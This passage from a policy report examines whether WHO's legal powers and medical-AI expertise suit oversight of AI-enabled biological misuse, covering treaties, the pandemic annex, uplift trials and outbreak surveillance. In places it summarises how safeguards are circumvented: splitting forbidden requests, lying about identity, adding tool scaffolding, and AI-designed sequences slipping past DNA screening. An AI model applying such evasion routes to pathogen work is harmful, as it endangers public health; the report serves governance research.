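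The IHR would be hard to apply to the release of an AI model, even if the company's own tests showed that the model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. A creative lawyer might call the release an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. But under the IHR governments report events within their own territory, and people in any country can use a model over the internet. In the five cases that Anthropic disclosed, the users had hidden which country they were in, so it would be unclear which government should report them.

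Governments also have to tell WHO about some risks outside their territory, but only when they see infected people, disease-carrying animals or insects, or contaminated goods crossing a border. Data and software are not on that list. The four questions for officials are about things like cases, deaths and travel. The IHR exclude law enforcement and security measures from the "health measures" that WHO may recommend, so WHO could not use the regulations to advise a government to shut down a model or arrest a user.

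It makes sense for the IHR to start with events. The SARS outbreak of 2003 made revising the IHR more urgent, because governments clearly needed to report a new disease quickly. Doctors can count patients and WHO can ask for laboratory results, but a dangerous capability is harder to define. Any laboratory that grows influenza to make vaccines has one, and so do many military research centres. A duty to report every capability would overwhelm WHO with notices about legitimate work, and governments would refuse to describe their defence research.

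The drawback is that the rules start to apply late. With a natural disease, there is often nothing specific to report until an animal or a person is infected, but an AI company may have something to report months before any outbreak, because it can learn that its model is helping someone with a pathogen.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its annex

The Assembly used its treaty power under Article 19 to adopt the Pandemic Agreement (World Health Assembly, 2025, the adopting resolution). *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists provisions on spreading research and development more widely, transferring technology, training an emergency workforce and setting up a global supply network. These provisions would help countries deal with an engineered outbreak as much as a natural one.

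The Pandemic Agreement's limits on WHO's staff go beyond lockdowns and vaccine mandates. It gives the Secretariat no authority "to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law, as quoted in *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. WHO therefore could not use the Agreement to make a government regulate its AI companies.

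However, the clause does not stop governments from accepting duties towards one another or WHO from signing contracts with companies. The annex could lead to many such contracts. Under its system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), participating manufacturers would receive samples and genetic sequences. In return, they would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they were producing for a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share, according to the Agreement's text as published by WHO.

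This exchange depends on knowing who has used a pathogen's sequence. A country whose scientists upload a new virus's sequence can hardly claim anything from a company that downloaded it anonymously. Biosecurity specialists want to know who downloads dangerous sequences for a different reason. The open letter of February 2026 brought the two concerns together.

### The scientists' letter

Five scientific organisations, four individual scientists and 15 campaign groups signed the letter. Third World Network, a signatory that follows trade and health negotiations on behalf of developing countries, published it as *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026). The title is a little misleading, since most of the signatories are campaign groups, many of which work on farming, biodiversity or trade.

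The signatories argued that someone can now misuse a virus without obtaining a sample from a laboratory. Once its sequence is public, a person with the right skills can order matching DNA and assemble the genome. Suppliers often check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but AI can generate new sequences that such checks miss. The draft annex mentioned existing laws on biosafety and export control in general terms, and did not clearly require recipients of a sequence to give their names. The letter also quoted a review of genome databases which found that many allowed downloads without a login and none of those examined required two-factor authentication.

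IT for Change and the other signatories made five requests:

1. Identify everyone who receives samples or sequences, and bind them by contract to minimum safety and security rules.
2. Require researchers to report to WHO any work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more likely to cause a pandemic.
3. Make the laboratories and databases that hold the material answerable to WHO's members, and have them keep logs of who uses it.
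4. Require users to report laboratory accidents, infections and breaches of their computer systems.
5. Set up a way to track samples and sequences after they leave the database.

None of the requests mentions AI developers, but the contracts could apply to some of them. A company that took sequences from the system to train a biological design tool would be a recipient like any other, and its contract might require it to keep the model secure. At least for the pathogens the system covers, the contract might also require the company to restrict its training data, as Evo 2's developers did voluntarily.

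The argument for identifying users is fairly strong, because registration is a small burden for an honest scientist. The evidence on AI is weaker. To show that a chatbot might help a malicious amateur, the letter cited a 2023 report of a classroom exercise, which is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The proposals would also do less than the letter implied. Sequences of many dangerous viruses have been public for years, and an annex cannot make them private again, so it would mostly protect against misuse of pathogens that scientists have not found yet.

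Opponents of registration appeal to open science, and their objection is reasonable in an outbreak, when delays in sharing a sequence can delay tests and vaccines. The signatories replied that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science also asks governments to guard against harmful uses. Registration need not be slow if scientists can do it once, before an emergency. But weak identity checks would make a register less effective, and a malicious user could try to get the data from a colleague who had registered honestly.

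### The annex in December 2026

No government appears to have answered the letter directly. Later negotiations have taken up some of its requests, usually because of money and access to vaccines. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the September round raised contracts. This overlaps with the letter's first request, though a contract that requires a company to donate vaccines does not necessarily require it to guard its data.

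In *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, Cullinan (2026) reports that the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, was worried about the tone of the talks and warned that the dispute over access to pathogens could derail the whole agreement. He was criticising the wider quarrel, not the letter's concerns about security.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the September round. The account comes from Third World Network, which signed the letter, and relies partly on conversations with delegates. Governments were moving towards a process in which a country that detects a pathogen would assess and identify it, WHO would be notified, and designated bodies would make the samples and sequences available, each with a permanent identifier.

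The identifiers would partly meet the fifth request. Anyone who found a sequence in a product or dataset could use them to trace it to its source, but not to find out who had read the file.

Governments still disagreed about whether any of these steps should be a legal duty and about when a country should notify WHO. Many richer countries wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other governments wanted a risk assessment first, because scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it poses no immediate danger to people. The 24-hour proposal would involve WHO earlier than the IHR usually do, at the discovery of a pathogen, but still later than when an AI company sees a suspicious request.

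The draft's definition of a pathogen also matters for AI. It covers any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Negotiators were leaning towards identifying these with a regularly updated list and a set of criteria for new ones. A virus built from an AI design might meet the criteria, but a design that existed only on a computer probably would not, because it could not infect anyone.

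Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The two-week round that followed ended on 13 November without a finished text, and governments repeated their commitment to having one ready for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

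The annex is still unfinished in December 2026. If the Assembly adopts it in May, collecting the 60 ratifications could easily take another year or more, and the Agreement would take effect 30 days after the 60th.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention assigns to others

The BWC bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins that they cannot justify for peaceful purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production". Those words plainly cover a virus designed with AI, but not the AI model or the advice it generates, because neither is an agent or a toxin.

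The convention divides enforcement of the ban among governments and the UN. Each member must prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory, including those made by private individuals. Members consult one another when they have a concern. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, although any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. If the Council finds that a breach has put a member in danger, the other members of the convention have promised to help it. Under a separate arrangement, the UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons when a UN member state reports one, and may draw on WHO's expertise.

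The text of the BWC does not mention WHO. It leaves governments and the Security Council to decide whether an outbreak was an attack and who was responsible, much as the 1996 opinion would.

The BWC and the IHR leave the same gap. The BWC applies once someone sets out to make a biological agent for a weapon, and the IHR apply once there is a potential for disease. A company's discovery of a dangerous ability in its model may trigger neither, and no international body is responsible for receiving a report of it. National governments can deal with the company under their own laws, if they have relevant ones. Advocates of extending WHO's role can reasonably cite this gap, but under the principle of speciality the gap alone does not give WHO the power to fill it.

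### The legal basis for each role

1. *Advising.* Article 2 of the Constitution lets WHO give information and counsel on health, and Article 23 lets the Assembly make recommendations. These are enough for advice to laboratories, research funders and health ministries on AI-enabled biological risk. They would also cover advice to AI developers, as the LMM guidance already shows, as long as it was about preventing harm to health. No new instrument is necessary.

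2. *Setting standards.* Voluntary standards can rest on the same articles. A binding standard for checking DNA orders could be a regulation under Article 21, either as a procedure to prevent the spread of disease or as a safety rule for biological products in trade. Both readings are plausible and neither is certain. A binding standard for AI models would need a convention under Article 19, and its opponents would cite the 1996 opinion.

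3. *Collecting and sharing reports.* Articles 6 to 10 of the IHR already cover outbreaks and serious laboratory accidents of any origin. The PABS annex could add reports of risky research and security breaches if governments accepted the letter's requests. For attempts to misuse an AI model, companies could send WHO reports voluntarily. A duty to report them would require an amendment to the IHR, which any state that is party to them may propose, with a wider definition of an event and a rule for cases where nobody knows which country the user is in. That amendment would have to fit one of the five subjects in Article 21 as well.

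4. *Testing AI systems.* Article 2 also allows WHO to conduct health research. It could therefore test a model that is open to the public, or one that a company lends it, to learn how far the model might help to cause an outbreak. It has no right to see an unreleased model or a company's confidential results. To give it one, governments would have to write that right into their own laws or negotiate a convention.

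5. *Inspecting or enforcing.* No existing provision would support this. Under the IHR WHO can offer to help with an assessment on site, and the government can refuse. The new committee on the IHR has no power to punish, and the Pandemic Agreement gives WHO's staff no authority over national law. Governments would need a new treaty. If it set up inspections to find out whether companies or laboratories were helping to make weapons, it would be regulating armaments, and the Court's reasoning would place it with the UN or the BWC.

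## Whether expertise in medical AI carries over to biological misuse

The legal power to test a public AI model would not give WHO the skill to do it well. WHO's AI staff and advisers know about ethics, the clinical testing of medical tools, regulation and health data standards. How useful that knowledge would be depends on what an assessment of AI-enabled biological risk involves.

### How specialists assess the risk

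Specialists use five main methods, and a thorough assessment combines several of them.

Threat modelling means writing down who might attempt an attack, what skills and equipment they would have, which steps they would need to complete, and which of those steps an AI system could make easier. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks how much of the barrier to an attack is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time to try again after a failure. She thinks AI helps mainly with knowledge. The answer affects which tests are worth running, because a model that can pass a virology exam is more worrying if knowledge is the main obstacle.

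Knowledge tests put expert questions to the model itself and are easy enough to repeat on every new model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 the leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models had also passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. But *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

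Uplift trials compare people who have AI help with similar people who don't. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a different kind of test, describes them as expensive, slow and limited by ethics. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so the trials use written plans or harmless substitutes.

Safeguard tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *BioTIER*, for example, puts questions on biological topics directly to many models and records which ones answer. Testers can also try to trick a model into answering.

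Review of biological design tools is the least settled of the five. A protein design tool may not answer questions in words, so reviewers learn little from quizzing it. They can examine its training data, what it predicts well, and who can get a copy. EconoTimes reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and his colleagues called in 2024 for the US government to review the most concerning biological models before release.

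General-purpose models are making this review harder, because they may soon be able to build design tools themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), a blog post on OpenAI's safety report for its latest model, quotes the company's account of EUREKA-Bench. The test measures whether the model can invent new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus will infect.

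Companies do much of this work on their own models and sometimes bring in outsiders. For the same report, Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory project with three harmless organisms the model could carry out alone. Britain has the AI Security Institute and, since this year, an AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5, its domestic security service. Research groups such as SecureBio, RAND, Scale AI and Active Site have run or analysed the largest public studies. None of these companies, government bodies or research groups is a health agency.

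### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Zhang and colleagues found that AI had a large effect on work that people do at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, alternating between AI help and the internet alone. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat them on three of those four.

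The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the study is a limited guide to danger because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, the participants knew which group they were in, and nobody had to make anything work in a laboratory.

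Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Half the volunteers had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

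Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the result can't show that AI made no difference. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

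The smaller results lean towards a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group learned to grow cells, against 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

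The low completion rate started an argument about why AI had not helped more. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't easily learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that bad advice was also to blame. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original figures.

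That calculation may slightly overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers. But the team reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do today, and the effect is probably larger now. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with the newer models.

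Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to prevent it. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the trial's designers had expected to be difficult. But SecureBio staff worked on this essay, the reanalysis and the computer study, so the three are not independent.

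The most recent result points the other way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, without knowing which. Nobody did any laboratory work. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier.

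This is weak evidence of safety. A small trial will often miss a real difference. Comparing two AI models also tests only whether Beam adds to an existing danger, so a developer could pass that test every year while the danger grew.

All of these trials studied novices, but the misuse that has come to light mostly seems to involve people with training. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users in the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September as scientists. Jetelina writes that one case, on making a virus spread more easily between people, may have been linked to a state or military research group. Anthropic closed the accounts but did not claim that the users meant harm. A trial of undergraduates can't show how much AI helps someone who already runs a laboratory.

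### Which skills carry over

The table compares what this work requires with what WHO's AI staff, its expert group and the joint programme with ITU and WIPO already do.

| Skill | What assessing biological risk takes | What WHO's medical AI work offers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | Fair comparison groups, measures of success fixed in advance, assessors who don't know who had AI | Years of asking for randomised trials and independent evaluation | Mostly |
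| Access to models | Unreleased versions, sometimes with safeguards off | Voluntary cooperation with companies on health products | No |
| Knowledge of pathogens | Judging which steps are hard and whether a model's advice would work | Little among its AI experts, though WHO has specialists elsewhere | Only with colleagues' help |
| Testing against an adversary | Practice at getting round safeguards | Advice that developers should do it | Barely |
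| Handling secret results | Deciding who may see a dangerous finding | Protecting patients' records | Partly |

Expertise in study design carries over best because the strongest laboratory trial was run much like a drug trial. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, had an independent statistician assign people to groups, and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI. An ethics board approved the protocol, and the team followed CONSORT, the usual reporting rules for clinical trials. WHO's experts would recognise all of these methods. They would also understand why another OpenAI test that Turner describes had the model predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. Like the focus group's benchmarks, the test used cases that the model could not have seen in training.

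Experience with drug trials could mislead people judging uplift trials, though. If a drug trial fails to show a benefit, the drug stays off the market, so a small, uninformative trial does little harm to patients. If an uplift trial fails to show uplift, the company may take that as a reason to release the model, even if the trial was too small to detect it.

Outliers can also matter more in a study of misuse than in a test of a treatment. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works for most patients has good reason not to give much weight to one extraordinary recovery. But it may take only one capable person to cause an outbreak, so the result of a novice who does far better than everyone else with a model's help could be the most important in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using the average from their own study as an estimate of the worst case.

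Medical statisticians have a method for the first problem. An equivalence trial is large enough to rule out any difference bigger than a limit chosen beforehand. Hong and colleagues point out, however, that specialists have not agreed on how much uplift for a novice is meaningful. Choosing that limit means deciding how much risk the public should bear for the benefits of a model, and WHO's ethicists and regulators could contribute to that decision without expertise in virology.

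WHO's work on medical AI has given it few of the company relationships it would need to get access to models and test them for biological misuse. Hong and colleagues ran models with their safety filters off, which probably required the companies' cooperation, and the companies that matter most were largely absent from WHO's joint programme. This difficulty is not permanent, since companies already give some outside testers access.

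People who test a medical tool usually give it the cases it is meant for. Adversarial testers act like users trying to get around its safeguards, so they lie about who they are, split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, or move the work to different software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test in which adding software for planning and using other tools let a system give help that the model alone would have restricted. WHO's guidance recommends that developers do adversarial testing, but recommending it takes much less skill than doing it.

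Doctors also press one another to publish every trial, because hidden results can harm patients, but that habit could be dangerous in work on biological misuse. Hong and colleagues instead asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to weigh the risks of publishing, and the board authorised publication. WHO's AI staff know how to keep a patient's identity private, but recognising which sentence in a report would help an attacker is harder. It is also unclear whether governments and companies would trust WHO with such a report.

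### Outbreak detection in Berlin

WHO also has a group that works with AI on outbreaks, the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence. It opened in Berlin in 2021 with German funding, after COVID-19 exposed gaps in the world's ability to detect new diseases. The Hub belongs to WHO's emergencies programme, not to the department that writes the advice on medical AI.

WHO's best-known tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which it developed with the European Commission. EIOS collects news reports, social media posts and other public information, and uses AI to pick out possible signs of an outbreak. Health officials filter this information by source, place and disease, read the results and decide what to check. More than 125 of WHO's member states now use EIOS, according to a WHO announcement carried by allAfrica (2026).

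In October 2026 the hub published a strategy for the next five years, WHO's *Public health intelligence for a safer world*. By 2030 it wants every country to be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. It plans to do this through five initiatives:

- EIOS, for scanning public sources.
- The International Pathogen Surveillance Network, which helps countries to read the genomes of new pathogens.
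- The Collaboratory, a network of more than 2,000 specialists in modelling and data who can help when a new threat appears.
- The Collaborative Surveillance Initiative, under way in more than 83 countries, which helps countries to detect threats across human, animal and environmental health.
- A new programme to build secure systems for sharing health data and to support the responsible use of AI.

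The hub is also building an AI-powered simulator that compares ways of controlling an outbreak. Its partners include the G7's partnership against weapons of mass destruction, according to WHO Pandemic Hub's *10 ways the WHO Hub in Berlin keeps the world safe*, so the hub already has some contact with people who worry about deliberate attacks.

Several teams have measured how well EIOS works, but no one has done the same for WHO's guidance on medical AI. The most careful evaluation, *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026), comes from Germany's public health institute and followed its staff for two weeks in July 2023. The staff reported 20 signals of possible threats to Germany. Their usual set of 56 sources in EIOS had caught 15 of them on the day, and a wider set of more than 1,000 sources caught 16. The wider set was also about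 half a day faster, but using it meant screening 35,546 articles instead of 1,138.

Those are good results, although the evaluators could count only threats that the institute had noticed, so the true share is probably lower. Speed is the bigger problem for the 24-hour goal. The institute took a median of two days to get a signal from EIOS into its report, partly because nobody was on duty at weekends. The new strategy starts counting earlier, when the threat first appears, and officials often can't date that until much later.

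PAHO (2025) studied 17 countries it had trained to use EIOS. The share of events that national authorities were the first to detect and report rose from 68% to 85% in the year after training. Frequent users cut their reporting time from 14 days to 11, and occasional users from 13 to 7. The share first reported nationally fell in countries that barely or never used EIOS. These results are encouraging, but they may partly reflect that countries with stronger health services are more likely to keep using a new tool, and 11 days is still much longer than one day.

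In *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found 425 events in almost 100,000 articles over five months of 2023. They spotted eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them, though WHO may already have known about some of the eight and been checking them. But in an older comparison, *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, EIOS caught no outbreak on time in 19 of the 24 countries studied.

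The hub's experience is more relevant than the medical AI work to one of the five roles, collecting and sharing reports. Its staff know about pathogens, work with national authorities every day, and have practice at finding a few important signals among thousands of irrelevant ones. If AI companies began to report suspicious requests, someone would have to set the threshold for a report, and the German figures show how quickly the work grows when the threshold drops. The German team chose its signals with the IHR's four questions about serious events, plus a fifth about media interest. A similar short list might work for misuse.

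The hub is a much weaker foundation for testing AI models. EIOS reads public sources, and in Germany all four of the signals it missed came from restricted ones, such as the EU's early warning system and the team's own mailbox. Signs of someone misusing an AI model would nearly always be in private records too. Once people are ill, the hub can help doctors and governments find out sooner what they are dealing with. That supports leaving pathogens to WHO more than extending WHO's AI work to testing models.

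### Commissioning or certifying other testers

Advocates of a larger role can reply that WHO does not need to test anything itself. It could pay specialists to run trials, or certify that a company's or institute's tests meet an agreed standard. WHO already does something similar for medicines through its prequalification programme, which assesses products and the laboratories that check them so that UN agencies and poorer countries know which to trust.

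This reply is partly convincing. The trials of 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare because each used its own rules. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet and switched the safety filters off. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison with safeguards in place, and Beam's developer compared one model with another. A health ministry that read all three could easily conclude that the experts disagree, when in fact they asked different questions. WHO could bring specialists together to agree on what every trial report should state: who took part, what they were compared with, whether the safeguards were on, and how both the average and the best participants did. This is close to what the joint programme has tried to do for medical AI, and it would not require secret information.

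Certifying the results is harder because WHO would have to recognise testers' mistakes. A good trial statistician could see that Beam's small sample does not justify its conclusion. But in the other trial, people who understand DNA assembly had to read laboratory notebooks to discover that 27 novices had used the wrong materials. A certifier who checked only the randomisation and the blinding would have approved the original count. WHO would therefore need some biosecurity specialists of its own even if it never ran a test, and experience with medical AI would not be their main qualification.

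Commissioning does not solve the problem of access either, because a contractor chosen by WHO would still need the company to hand over the model. It also would not make the trials faster. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and two of the three companies had released newer models before the eight weeks were over. A certificate would have to name the exact version tested, the tools connected to it and the date, and governments would need to treat it as out of date soon afterwards.

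A WHO certificate could also do harm. Ministries without their own experts would value it most and be least able to notice a mistake. If WHO approved a test that missed a real danger, its reputation in medicine would make the false reassurance more persuasive. WHO could reduce that risk by certifying only how a test was done and leaving national institutes to judge whether a model is safe, but most of the countries that need help don't have such an institute.

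## WHO's existing work on dangerous pathogens and dual-use research

WHO wrote about biological weapons half a century before it wrote about AI. The World Health Assembly passed a resolution on the subject in 1969, and in 1970 WHO published a report on the health aspects of chemical and biological weapons, which it updated in 2004. Its more recent work is mostly about civilian research, where scientists handle dangerous pathogens for good reasons. People who want WHO to handle pathogens and other bodies to handle AI models are relying on this record, so it matters what the work covers and whether anyone has put it into practice.

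### The 2022 framework

The central document is WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). WHO wrote it with five working groups of outside experts, after talks with science academies, journal publishers and research funders. It combines biosafety (preventing accidental infections and leaks), laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research, three subjects that many countries handle separately.

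One of WHO's examples is an experiment aimed at controlling mice as pests, in which researchers accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent. The result was worrying even without a leak, because it could interest someone who wanted to make a virus deadlier.

To help people recognise such work, WHO describes a 2004 list from the US National Research Council of seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they start. They include making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen spread more easily and helping it evade tests. The list is about what happens to the microbe, so it applies equally to changes that an AI tool suggested. WHO points out that lists go out of date as technology advances, and its framework also covers fields such as genome editing and neuroscience.

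The framework rests on nine values:

- health, safety and security
- responsible stewardship of science
- integrity
- fairness
- openness, transparency, honesty and accountability
- inclusiveness and collaboration
- social justice
- justice between generations
- public education, engagement and empowerment

These are about as general as WHO's six principles for medical AI, but some of the attached commitments are firmer. Before a risky project begins, people from several disciplines should ask whether the risks are proportionate to the benefits, whether a safer experiment would be equally useful, and whether to change the design or the publication plans. In rare cases, authors may have to leave out part of a study when they publish it, and the published version should say so.

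WHO admits that openness and security can conflict. It gives no rule for choosing between them and asks only that people decide openly and accountably. Still, the framework accepted some limits on publication, going further than WHO's papers on medical AI did two years later.

### What each party has to do

WHO gives a role to nearly everyone who handles a risky project, such as a virologist's plan to alter a bird virus to learn whether it could infect people.

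- The virologist assesses the risks first. WHO's checklist for scientists asks whether a different method or organism would make the experiment safer, and whether someone could misuse the results.
- Her university is the second check. In Britain, an internal committee must review any work on genetic modification and can refuse permission.
- The funder can make the grant conditional on a plan for managing the risks. If scientists or institutions neglect their duties, WHO suggests that funders consider reviewing the grants they already hold.
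- The journal can ask specialists to look for dangerous details in the paper, and can have the authors remove them.
- The company that makes the DNA can check the order and the customer, as a group of leading suppliers agreed to do in 2009.
- The government sets the legal rules. WHO asks governments whether they have an inventory of stored pathogens and another of dual-use research, and whether anyone audits the laboratories.

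The virologist's project would therefore face several reviews, and a later one could catch a mistake made earlier. But the reviews depend on national rules, and WHO found that few countries had legislation aimed at dual-use research. Existing oversight often covers only publicly funded work. Canada is an exception because its law requires any organisation to assess the dual-use risks of its research, whoever funds it. A country that followed Canada's example would be better prepared for AI, because companies do much of the work on AI.

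WHO also offers governments a template for comparing their options. Governments list possible measures, such as a code of conduct or a reporting rule, and score each one against goals like fewer accidents or faster detection. WHO filled in the template with made-up scores as an example, and stressed that the right mix of measures depends on the country. This flexibility makes the framework usable in Uganda as well as Canada, but WHO says the framework does not set specific standards, so there is no way to judge whether a country complies with it.

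### AI in the framework

The framework lists AI among the fields merging with biology, along with chemistry and nanotechnology. WHO warned that existing rules may not cover the risks of combining these fields. It mentioned that AI for drug discovery could identify toxic molecules, and that AI could also assist cyberattacks and produce fake videos and text.

The framework does not give AI developers a separate role. The private companies it describes are in biotechnology, agriculture and pharmaceuticals. WHO encourages anyone without a checklist to write one using the questions in the existing checklists.

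A company that builds a biological design tool could do this fairly easily. Choosing the training data is much like designing an experiment, and releasing the model is much like publishing a paper. At both points, the company could ask whether a safer choice would serve its users equally well. The checklist fits a general-purpose model less well because it assumes a project with a stated aim, which a committee can examine before the work begins. A chatbot's developer cannot list in advance what millions of people will ask of it.

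WHO planned to review the framework three to five years after publication, between September 2025 and September 2027. The review is the natural time to add a checklist for AI developers.

### The framework in use

A country that adopts the framework follows six steps: it assesses risks and benefits, settles its values and goals, identifies the people involved, chooses its measures, puts them in place, and reviews the results. Uganda has piloted the framework, and WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* presents the pilot report as a key resource. WHO Africa's page introduces the pilot by citing the convergence of biology, biotechnology and AI, but gives no results. A convincing result would be a Ugandan committee that changed or stopped a project after using WHO's checklists.

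Elsewhere, WHO has mostly introduced people to the framework. WHO's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) describes an online meeting in December 2024 for 66 laboratory scientists and experts in India. The training course on dual-use research is available in several languages, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. These efforts are useful where scientists have never heard of dual-use research, and WHO considers lack of awareness a basic problem, but they are not evidence that laboratories have changed what they do.

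WHO's advisory group on the subject has 20 members, appointed for two years. It first met in Geneva in January 2024, and the latest meeting report on its page covers 22 January 2025. After the first meeting, a member and a colleague wrote in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024) that transparency was key to the whole framework.

The group's tasks include identifying gaps in research oversight and, if WHO asks, advising on a system for reporting problems. WHO could apply that second task to AI by asking the group to work out what a useful report of attempted misuse would contain and who should see it.

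WHO lists AI among the disciplines the group should cover, but the members work in biosafety, virology, epidemiology, law and government, and none holds a post in AI. They could judge whether an AI model's advice on growing a virus was sound, but would probably need help assessing the model's safeguards.

The group has said little in public about AI in 2026. It helped write WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (February 2026). WHO says there that science often moves faster than regulation, but the seven-page document does not mention AI. Its advice to companies is for those in the life sciences. WHO also mistakenly says that the framework does not explicitly refer to biodefence research, although the framework names biodefence laboratories among the places where risks can arise. WHO announced a forthcoming tool for evaluating how countries manage biological risks.

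WHO has a separate advisory group on the links between health and security. In July 2024 its members met officials from INTERPOL, the chemical weapons inspectorate and the UN's disarmament office, according to WHO. Some of WHO's staff and advisers therefore already deal with the security bodies that any serious work on AI misuse would have to involve.

### The meeting with journal publishers

On 30 September 2025 WHO brought together major scientific publishers, journal editors and a publisher of preprints (papers posted before peer review). WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. Some journals ask authors to declare whether their work could be misused, send papers that raise concerns to specialists, and pass the hardest cases to senior staff. But publishers define dual-use research in different ways, and there is no international standard for weighing its risks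 against its benefits. If one journal rejects a paper over these risks, its author could submit it to another with looser rules.

The participants named AI as one of the challenges. They concluded, among other things, that publishers need more expertise in emerging fields and better ways to manage sensitive data and code. The conclusion about data and code is more relevant to biological design tools than most of WHO's work is, because the code and the trained model can be more useful to an attacker than the article that describes them.

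Journals still have limited influence over whether models are released. They can require a model to stay private as a condition of publication, and an academic who needs publications will probably agree. But a company can release the same kind of model on its own website without a paper, and the participants recognised alternative publication routes as a weakness. Journals also see research when it is nearly finished, and by then the researchers may have shared the model with colleagues.

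### Laboratory biosecurity

The framework covers all stages of research, while WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) focuses on the laboratory. It replaces a 2006 edition and gives practical advice on subjects such as screening staff, controlling access, keeping inventories, transporting samples and destroying dangerous material in an emergency. Computer security has become a larger part of laboratory biosecurity. Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* connected the new edition to a recent cyberattack on South Africa's laboratories.

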